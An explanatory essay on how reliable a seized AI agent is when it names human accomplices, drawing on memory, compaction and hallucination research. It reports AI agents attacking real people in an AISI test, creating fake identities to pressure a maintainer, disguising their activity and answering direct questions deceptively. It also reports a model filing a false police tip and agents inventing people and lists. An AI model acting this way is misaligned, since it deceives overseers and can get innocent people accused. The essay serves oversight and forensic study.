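# How far to trust an AI system that names its human accomplices

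## What it means for an AI system to name its accomplices

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It can write to strangers, try to persuade them, or pay them to carry a parcel across town. If the agent is committing a crime, whether or not its user ordered it, some of these people may be helping it. Investigators who later seize the system can start a copy and ask who the helpers were. The copy may immediately give full names, and the investigators then have to decide how far to believe it.

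The questioned copy is the running copy of the AI system that investigators question. A contact is anyone the system dealt with, whatever that person knew or did. An accomplice is a contact who knowingly helped the system do wrong. A named person is anyone the questioned copy identifies as an accomplice. That person may turn out to be an accomplice, a contact who knew nothing, someone the system never dealt with, or someone who doesn't exist.

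The hiring is already easy to observe. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible one day in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can post jobs for people. Of these, 99 were posted through software channels. People can use the same channels, so an AI may not have been in charge of all 99, but the count would also miss tasks posted through automated browsers. The median price was $25 per worker. Some tasks had room for 500 workers, and the 303 together drew 50,953 applications. Simple screening rules flagged 52 tasks as abusive, one of them wrongly, including requests to open fraudulent accounts or impersonate someone. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises the AI doing the hiring as a person.

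As of early December 2026, there is no known public case of investigators asking a seized AI system to name people it had recruited, so evidence on how far to trust such names has to come from related experiments and cases.

The closest real event was a test in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, invented several online identities, and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the change. A maintainer caught the code and refused. If someone had later asked a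 copy of that agent who had supported its proposal, the copy could have read the discussion page and sincerely named people who never existed.

In a second case, Viviani's *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that a model had posed as someone with information about an unsolved killing, which Anthropic and the police both confirmed. The model used a form on a police website, and a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic. The tip was unprompted and the model had no connection to the crime, so we can learn little about memory from it, but it shows that a model can submit invented testimony through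 the same channel as a witness.

### Why investigators would want to ask

In a human conspiracy, the police can arrest one member and offer a deal in return for naming the others. When an AI agent coordinates the crime, there may be no human organiser to arrest. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money and returns to find a working pyramid scheme. The agent has hired people to set up a company and organise its meetings. The user intended no crime, the developer foresaw none, and the agent has no legal personhood. Each hired person may know only about their own errand. In that case, the system, which investigators now hold as evidence, is the only party that dealt with everyone.

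A copy also seems a convenient witness because it does not tire and investigators can ask it the same question a thousand times from the same starting point. But they need it least when they have good records. AISI's staff, for example, reconstructed events by scanning and reading the transcripts of their runs. Investigators are most tempted to question a copy when the transcripts are missing or damaged, which may also be when it has the least information to go on.

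So persuading the copy to be honest solves only part of the problem. An honest answer can be no better than the information it is based on, and where that information is stored depends on how these systems work.

### How a language model produces a name

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains, the model takes the sequence so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A separate rule, the decoding policy, then picks one. That token joins the sequence and the calculation runs again. If *c* is the text that the model starts from, the probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

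p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose an investigator asks who collected a certain parcel, and nothing in the model's input shows who did. In this invented example, the first token might be "Daniel" with probability 0.4, "Maria" with 0.25, and "I", the start of "I don't know", with 0.15, while other openings share the rest. If the decoding policy samples from these probabilities, about four in ten answers will begin with "Daniel". "Daniel" then becomes part of the text, and the model generates a surname to follow it. If the input had included a message from a Daniel Okafor confirming the pickup, most of the probability would probably have gone to that name, but the finished sentence could have been the same.

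The copy's answer also depends on the decoding policy. If the policy always picks the most likely token, the copy will answer "Daniel" every time, and an investigator could easily mistake that consistency for memory. Further training can make the copy more likely to say "I don't know", but that doesn't give it the missing name.

What the model has to draw on comes from its weights, its context window and, in many agents, a memory store.

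The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold whatever the model knows without being shown it. Lin describes them as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. They do not change while the agent works, so unless somebody has trained the model again since, they hold nothing about the agent's dealings with a courier it hired last month. They may, however, hold public facts about another person with the same name.

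The context window is the text the model can read while it produces an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. An agent that has just exchanged messages with a courier can read those messages only until they drop out of its window.

A memory store is a set of notes or extracted facts that an agent saves and rereads later. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard old memories, writes the store as a set of statements M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. In the simplest arrangement, the software joins all the statements to the new question q to form a prompt, p = [M ‖ q], and the model generates its answer from p. The model therefore reads a saved name as text in its prompt, much as a new employee reads a predecessor's notes.

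In many agents, the model also writes those notes. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes each update to an agent's memory as a function of the existing memory, the agent's latest action and what it observed next. The paper reports that errors can enter at any stage of this loop, including when the agent writes memories. A note that "Daniel agreed to help" may be a fair summary of what Daniel wrote, or it may have been wrong when the model wrote it.

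"A copy of the system" can therefore mean very different things. Investigators who have only the weights have a model with the same skills and habits as the original. It has no record of anyone the original dealt with, but it can still produce names if asked.

### Confabulation and lying

Neurologists have long known patients who do something similar. They call it confabulation, the unintended production of false accounts, typically by people with damaged memories. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reviews studies in which bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Most were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for a single real episode. A listener who does not know the patient's history usually cannot tell these from true memories.

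Their patient MG even described a friend who did not exist. While waiting for a brain scan, MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for the scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, because the story was plausible and explained why MG was there.

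Challenging a patient who confabulates may only add to the story. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. Asked how he could already have four children, he replied that they were adopted. The children were his own, but he believed both answers. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that such patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

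Researchers have also applied the word "confabulation" to language models, with varying definitions. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* treats the models' errors as functionally analogous to human confabulation, but says the human kind occurs in a conscious system. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulation more narrowly as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, despite identical instructions. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong.

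Confabulation here means a false account that fills a gap in memory or knowledge and is given without intent to deceive. An investigator needs this broader sense because it includes consistent errors, and a wrong name that the system repeats harms the same innocent person every time.

If a copy is lying, it has the true name, and an incentive or a well-chosen question might bring it out. Pressing a confabulating copy is likely to produce more confabulation, because it doesn't have the true name. Calling a confabulating copy sincere need not imply anything about its inner life. Lin recommends keeping words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, and "sincere" can be used the same way, to mean that nothing in the process that produces the copy's answer is directed at misleading the questioner.

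A misaligned system, one that pursues ends its developers and users did not want, might fail that test. It could deliberately shield its real accomplices or accuse innocent people. This is a practical worry because, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's researchers later studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the same test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its conduct. Checks for honest error do not remove the risk of deceit, because a deceptive copy could give consistent, modest, plausible answers and still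 leave out the most important accomplice.

### Contacts and accomplices

Even a copy with an accurate list of everyone it dealt with could misidentify which of them were accomplices. Krook describes an agent that splits a planned terrorist attack into errands and hires a different person for each. One buys fertiliser, another a backpack; others rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal. Under English law, someone who did only one of them without knowing the purpose is an innocent agent, a person through whom someone else commits a crime. In *Saunders & Archer*, an old case Krook uses to illustrate the principle, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder and did not convict her.

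Not knowing that the work is criminal is different from not knowing who the employer is. On RentAHuman, workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had hired them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the poster-type field read "human" in 300 of the 303 records, including all 99 from software channels. A worker could therefore work for an AI for weeks without knowing it. That alone does not determine guilt, because someone who knowingly opens fraudulent accounts is committing fraud, whoever is paying. Some cases are unclear. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

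When a questioned copy calls someone an accomplice, it claims that the system dealt with this person and that the person knew what the work was for. The system's only evidence for the second claim is the person's messages and behaviour, and someone who cheerfully replies "no problem, happy to help" may know the full purpose of the work or nothing about it. In the AISI incident, the contacts who were not accomplices included the maintainer who refused the code and, on any broad reading of "contact", the member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

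Believing a wrong name can put an innocent person through a search, an arrest or the loss of a job, and it draws investigators away from whoever did help. When hiring is cheap, even a low error rate can affect many people. If a copy of the system wrongly described 2% of the workers on one 500-person task as knowing helpers, ten people would come under suspicion. But dismissing a correct name may leave a real accomplice free to destroy records, move money or help another copy of the same system. Asking for more proof protects innocent people but also lets more accomplices go. How much proof to ask for depends on what investigators plan to do with the name, since a discreet look at payment records harms an uninvolved person far less than an arrest does.

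## Finding out what the questioned copy could remember

When a questioned copy names someone, investigators first have to find out where it could have got the name. The copy may have read it in the original conversation, in a summary of that conversation or in a memory store. If someone has trained the model on records of the episode, the name may come from its weights. If the copy had none of these, the name is a guess. The copy's answer can sound the same in every case, so investigators have to use the system's files to work out which one applies.

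### The conversation and its summaries

A copy's best source is the original conversation, if that is still in its context window. If a courier's messages are there, the copy can quote them and an investigator can check the quotation. These messages show what somebody using the courier's account wrote. But the window also holds the agent's own statements, and its remark to a third person that "the courier is on board" is only the agent's opinion. Transcripts of phone calls need care too, because speech software assigns each line to a speaker. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, point out that a word credited to the wrong speaker can attach a commitment to the wrong person.

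Agents that run for weeks rarely keep the whole conversation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called compaction. As the window fills up, the software sends the entire conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, and the summary then replaces the conversation. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with whatever has happened since. In the notation of *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), where Mₜ₋₁ is the previous summary and Hₜ the history since then, each step is roughly:

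Mₜ = summarise(Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

A name from the first week of a two-month scheme may have passed through dozens of these steps, and the agent can no longer read the original messages.

Some of what compaction removes cannot be recovered. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can give the same result under the compaction step C, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose that in one history a driver asked what was in the boxes and got an answer that plainly described stolen goods, while in the other the driver never asked. That difference could decide whether the driver was an accomplice, but both histories could be compacted to "driver collected the boxes". Questioning the copy could not then reveal which history was real, because the copy reads the same text either way.

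Summaries can also add things. According to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), OpenAI flagged instructions that models had written to themselves in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries during training and 0.27% of another's. In one case, the agent later obeyed restrictions that it had invented before the compaction. In the paper's own experiments, one summary turned a single rejection into an approval rule that was not in the underlying record. These errors concern rules, so the percentages don't measure how often a summary would invent a person.

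The copy may not know that anything is missing from its record. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary restates the agent's situation in a new voice, which can change what seems settled. It also notes that an agent has little reason to look for what the software removed if it doesn't know about the removal. Some software tells the model that it is reading a summary. If the software doesn't, a copy asked whether its record is complete could sincerely say yes.

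Some evidence suggests that compaction does little harm. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with million-token windows did about equally well on long tasks whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But an agent can often finish a programming task without remembering who said what, so this is only weak evidence that it would remember names correctly. The study also tested saving the full text to a file before each compaction. This did not consistently help the agents, but an investigator who found such a file could read the original conversation.

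### Project Vend

Many agents also keep notes, and Project Vend is the clearest public example of what can go wrong with them. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chatted with customers on Slack and could email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

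On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

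Claudius's notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. In the notes, security explained that somebody had modified Claudius to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the baffled staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic never established what triggered the episode.

If investigators had started a copy from those notes a month later and asked who had told it about the joke, it would have read the notes correctly and named Anthropic's security team. In March, a real employee was there to say that Sarah didn't exist, but someone who read the notes later wouldn't have had that warning.

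Investigators should treat a model's notes as its testimony, not as an infrastructure log, even when both are stored in the same folder. The computer's timestamp might show that Claudius saved the note on 1 April, but not that the meeting happened. To check that, investigators would have to look at records that Claudius did not write, such as Slack's own list of messages.

Newer models and better tools helped, but they didn't remove the problem. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and gave the agent a customer database. The shop eventually began to make money. Staff also voted on a name for a second agent, which was to act as chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for this name, and proposed changing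 it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. An investigator who checked only that Mihir existed and had dealt with the system would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was about his role. A copy that called an innocent contact an accomplice would be making the same kind of mistake.

False notes can also spread between agents. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents share a group chat, four agents spent part of 2025 organising a real event in San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them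 it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox, but found only the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and included three people it had contacted about venues.

AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* confirms that o3 made up the list and convinced the others. AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there, though a model wrote that summary and it may contain errors. An investigator who found the list in four agents' memories might have counted four witnesses, but there was only one source, and it was wrong. If it had been a list of accomplices, it would have named three real venue contacts.

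### How memory stores change what people said

Some agents use a memory product, in which a model extracts "facts" from each conversation and saves them. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compared two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, with a store that saved every message word for word. Kwon gave all three a passing remark that a fictional Alice had become an administrator, in five different wordings. Both products turned all five remarks into flat statements of fact, while the verbatim store turned none. One remark mentioned the news between a comment about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and gave the date only as "last Friday". mem0 saved it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and the calendar date makes the entry look as if it came from a personnel file.

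The five-out-of-five score measures whether the stored version had lost any mention of who made the remark. Kwon also scored the loss of tentativeness directly, using four different models for mem0's extraction, and got four or five out of five. Some of the remarks expressed little doubt to begin with, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday."

A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used real hedges and is closer to what an investigator would face. In 12 tries with different people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact. It recorded rumours as fact in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the source in all 12 cases where the remark gave one. It also kept the original message next to the new entry, so an investigator could still read what the person had said.

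Much of what an agent hears about people it hasn't met is rumour. If a contact writes "I heard Tomas is in on it", the memory store could easily end up with "Tomas is in on it", and a questioned copy would then treat that as settled. Kwon also tested how models treat such lines, by asking them to approve or refuse Alice's requests for access. A flat claim influenced their decisions about as much on its own as with a forged "system of record" label, and four of the five models followed a claim marked "reportedly" exactly as they followed a plain statement. So a copy may sound certain about Tomas only because of how the memory software phrased a line. Kwon built all these scenarios by hand, and they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

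An earlier paper by Kwon, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), found that models confidently repeat a wrong conclusion when their memory keeps it but drops the work behind it, and abstain when their memory is empty. A copy with a few surviving notes may therefore be a worse witness than a copy with none.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, and marked nearly 15,000 facts as worth remembering. To find where errors arise, they ran six memory systems on the conversations and checked each stage separately, with GPT-4o as the grader. The figures here are for the shorter of their two sets of conversations.

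At extraction, when the systems pick out facts to save, the accuracy of the saved entries ranged from 32% to 62%. Entries that matched one of the marked facts were at least 86% accurate, so most of the errors were in the other entries. At updating, the systems correctly revised between 5% and 62% of the facts that had changed, and nearly all the failures were changes they had missed. When a model then answered questions from the stored memories, 35% to 67% of its answers were right, 15% to 30% were wrong or made up, and the remaining answers were missing.

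Chen and colleagues also had the assistant mention false things that the user never confirmed, to see whether the systems would save them. MemOS, which captured the most true facts, ignored only 45% of these. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system still saves Mark. If investigators later asked a copy who had helped, it could name Mark, whom only the assistant had mentioned.

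Memory software can also mix up real people who share a first name, and an agent that hires through an online marketplace might deal with many of them. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, put ten public test conversations into one store and asked about speakers who shared a first name with another speaker. In 54.3% of cases, the prompt that the memory software assembled for the model contained a fact from a namesake's conversation. Filtering by who took part in the conversation reduced this to 30.1%. A more sophisticated method, which estimates which person a question is about, couldn't distinguish two people when the store listed both only as "john".

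A wrong fact in the prompt doesn't always reach the answer. In a related test, 154 prompts contained an out-of-date fact, which the larger of two small models repeated in 45 answers and the smaller in 67. Deng and Sinchaisri also made 60 requests for facts that weren't in the store. Every retrieval method without a specific check for missing facts returned the same type of fact about somebody else. Similarly, an investigator who asks who drove the van on Tuesday might get the name of whoever drove on Friday. The risk grows if several people used the seized agent, since *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, reports that these assistants can attach one person's conversation history to another.

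The notes that agents write about their own mistakes can also be wrong. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that write a short reflection after each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. The tasks were simulated household chores, and the model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. The agents wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the chores, and the researchers picked out the 16 on which the agent kept writing nearly the same thing. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 chores mentioned the right object. One agent, told to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the software restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

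A later model, gpt-4o-mini, didn't make this error on the same chores. All 142 of its reflections named the right object, though it had other problems, such as issuing parts of its plans as actions. Dixit and colleagues raised the old model's figure to 86% by having a program extract the failed actions from the log and give them to the model with the task. They had chosen the 16 chores for their repetitive notes, so 0 out of 121 doesn't show how often agents misremember in general. But the tomato example is relevant when a name turns up in many notes, because an agent that rereads its own notes can copy one early mistake many times. Fourteen matching entries may be no better evidence than the first entry alone.

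### Weights, or no record at all

A copy's weights can contain information about the episode only if somebody trained the model again afterwards, for instance if an operator used the agent's transcripts to improve it. A copy trained that way might produce a real contact's name without any text in its prompt to draw on, but neither the copy nor the investigator could trace the name to a particular message. A model trained after the case reached the news might also have learned names from press reports, including those of people the police had wrongly suspected.

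Investigators can often rule this out with dates. They need to know which version of the weights they have, when its training data ended, and whether anyone trained it further after the agent first contacted people.

A model may offer an explanation even when it has no record to draw on. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports on an investor whose shopping agent had ordered him 72 eggs. When asked why, the agent first gave a good answer, which was that it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list, but the list had no such line. A copy that has lost its records might name a person in the same way, perhaps by giving a default name, meaning one the model produces unusually often when nothing in its context identifies the person.

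### Tracing a name to its author

Before anyone questions the system, investigators should freeze it by copying all its files, and then run only duplicates, because running an agent can change the evidence. A long interview might trigger a compaction that deletes the last of the original messages. Memory software might also save the questions. If an investigator asks about Karim and the software saves the name, the copy may later recall Karim as a contact. Investigators should switch off memory-writing and web access in the duplicates and keep the full text of every prompt, including anything the software fetched from memory.

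The next step is to list everything the copy could read: the context window at the time of the seizure, every surviving summary, the agent's notes and its memory stores. The search should include entries the agent no longer uses. Deng and Sinchaisri's test system, for example, removes outdated facts from its search index but keeps them as history. For each item, investigators should record the period it covers and who or what wrote it. If no item covers the second week of May, a name the copy gives for that week has no source, unless a later note describes that week.

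They can then rank the sources, mainly by how much rewriting stands between the text and the contact's own words.

| Source, best first | What a name from it rests on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages, in the context window or a verbatim store | What the contact and the agent wrote at the time | The agent's own claims, shared names, wrong speaker labels |
| Summary | The model's account of messages it could then read | Lost doubts and details, additions, repeated rewriting |
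| Notes and extracted memories | The model's account, sometimes of one remark or of nothing | Rumour saved as fact, namesakes, events that never happened |
| Weights trained on the episode | Training on records of it | No line of text to check |
| None | A guess | The person may not exist |

The order is a rule of thumb. A note that quotes a message exactly is better than a summary the model has rewritten ten times, so investigators should move the note up the list.

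The last step is to trace each name to a line of text and find out who wrote that line. Investigators should search the files rather than ask the copy where it got the name, since it will just generate another answer. They should also search for account names and phone numbers, because a person may appear under several names or share a name with someone else.

In a hypothetical case, the copy says, "Maria Lopes arranged the van and knew what it was for." A search of the memory store finds an entry that the memory software wrote: "Maria Lopes arranged the van and is aware of the plan." In the saved messages from the same day, another contact, Daniel, wrote, "I think Maria can sort a van, pretty sure she knows." Nothing earlier mentions the surname Lopes.

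The accusation comes from two sources, Daniel and the memory software. The detail about the van comes from Daniel, who only thought that Maria could get one. He was also guessing that she knew about the plan. The surname comes from the memory software, which may have copied it from a record that no longer exists or generated it without any source. Investigators have found no message from any Maria, so there is no evidence yet that the agent ever dealt with her. Daniel did write to the agent, and investigators can ask him whom he meant.

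## How a sincere model produces a wrong name

A name that no message supports can be wrong in several ways, and each needs a different check. Suppose Owen Pritchard, a courier, knowingly moved stolen goods for an AI agent. Asked who helped, a copy of the agent might name Elena Vasquez, who doesn't exist. It might name Priya Nair, a real courier who never dealt with the agent. It might name Owen Pritchard but describe a dentist with the same name. Or it might name Sam Doyle, a warehouse clerk who did deal with the agent but thought the goods were legitimate.

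The copy could sincerely name a person who does not exist, name a real person who was never involved, match the right name to the wrong person, or give the right person the wrong role. Several of these errors begin when a model doesn't know the answer and guesses.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They argue that both main stages of training push models towards answers like these.

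In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model which misjudges many statements must also write many false ones. Leaving out some small corrections:

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

Models learn to judge spelling well because it follows patterns, but nothing about a stranger's name points to a birthday, so a model can't tell a true birthday it never learned from a false one. For facts of this sort, the paper shows that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably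 don't appear at all.

The identity of an agent's courier is an arbitrary fact too, with no appearances at all.

This proof covers base models, which have gone through pretraining only. The next stage, post-training, can teach a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise admitted ignorance would never invent anything. They say models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. When "I don't know" earns no points, a guess with probability p of being right still earns p points on average, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is.

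Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants. A guess then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a name with a 40% chance of being right loses five points on average. Police would want a high threshold before anyone accused a person of a crime, but most benchmarks in effect set it at zero. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't compare models trained under the two scoring rules, so it explains why guessing might persist but doesn't measure how much of it the scoring causes.

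### How often models are wrong about people

OpenAI (2025) published error rates for three of its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly known answers. The older o1 made things up 16% of the time, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%. OpenAI had expected the smaller o4-mini to contain less knowledge and make up more. It was less sure how to explain the rate for o3, which made more claims and so produced more right and more wrong answers.

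These models are now old, and the figures are mainly useful as a warning that a newer model isn't always more careful. Later in 2025, OpenAI ran seven models on FActScore, which checks the facts in biographies that a model writes. Without web browsing, their error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing, five models had error rates between 1.0% and 5.7%. But browsing helps only with people the web describes, and the web is unlikely to describe an agent's private dealings with a courier.

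For the newest models, the closest measure covers general knowledge, in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how many it got wrong when it could have declined:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to avoid guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79% of all questions correctly. An investigator should care more about the hallucination rate than about accuracy, because a copy with no record of the episode can get a name right only by luck, so it needs to decline rather than guess.

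A model that declines to answer in a test may still guess in an interview, because the wording of the question matters. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked 23 models about things that don't exist, such as invented festivals and train crashes. Gemini 3.6 Flash went wrong 9% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 31% of the time when asked what it was. The test left out people, but "Who drove the van?" likewise presumes that somebody did.

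A model can decline to answer and still make something up. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found that 11 contained false claims about something related. If a copy says that it doesn't know who drove the van but it may have been Priya, investigators should treat "Priya" as a guess.

### People who do not exist

When models invent people, they reuse default names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked nine versions of Claude to make up experts, with 30 requests for one person and 30 for a pair. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers about one expert. In answers about two experts, she often appeared with Marcus Chen.

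| Claude version, in order of release | Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Vasquez, when asked for two | Vasquez and Chen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% |

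No version used the name Marcus Chen in more than 6% of its answers about one expert, but Sonnet 4 used it in 30% of its answers about two. Chen and Vasquez would sometimes appear together by chance. In Opus 4's answers about two experts, Vasquez appeared in 37% and Chen in 27%, so if the names were independent, both would appear in about 10%. Both appeared in 20%. For Sonnet 4, the expected figure is 18% and the actual figure is 23%, or about five answers and seven out of 30, so the link is less clear in that version. Where the names are linked, a second accomplice's name may add nothing to the first, because the model tends to produce the two together.

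Other companies' models have their own defaults. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert, and paired that name with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. OpenAI's models tended to produce Elara Voss, but did not regularly pair it with another name. The default can also depend on the task. Brzozowski and Chung cite a separate test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an invented software developer Marcus Chen 100 times out of 100. A copy's default might therefore differ depending on whether it is asked who wrote some malicious code or who drove the van.

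Newer versions of Claude use the couple less, but unevenly. Brzozowski and Chung infer from the figures that the developer deliberately suppressed the names. Using one name less doesn't necessarily increase variety, since Elena Vasquez had replaced an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) used 20 models to write nearly 45,000 stories. With no countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. When the researchers banned the known favourites, the models settled on new ones. A published list of suspicious names will therefore go out of date, so investigators should make their own by questioning the same version of the model without the case files.

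All of these requests were for fiction, such as "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story." Nobody has shown that a model falls back on the same names when asked to recall a real accomplice. It is reasonable to infer that it would, because the same weights have to supply a name when the context doesn't, but a request for testimony might also make the model more likely to decline. The non-existent Sarah in Project Vend shared a first name with Sarah Chen, another of Claude's default names, but Sarah is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

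The best sign that a person is invented is that no account, phone number or payment in the infrastructure logs belongs to them. It also counts against a name if the model produces it without having seen the case files.

A web search is a much weaker check, because AI-written pages credit these people with jobs and publications. Brzozowski and Chung found Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen presented as the expert team on a volcano website. They also found 1,655 papers from non-existent journals on Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. An investigator who looked up the name could find publications, colleagues and perhaps a portrait.

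There are also real people called Elena Vasquez. If investigators search a population register for an invented name until they find a match in the right city, they will make a real person a suspect only because the names match.

### Real people who were never involved

A model may also name a real person because something about that person fits the question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* using pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Their example is a physicist who taught at a university and did *not* formulate special relativity. Given a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may still pick Einstein because his name appears so often near relativity in its training text.

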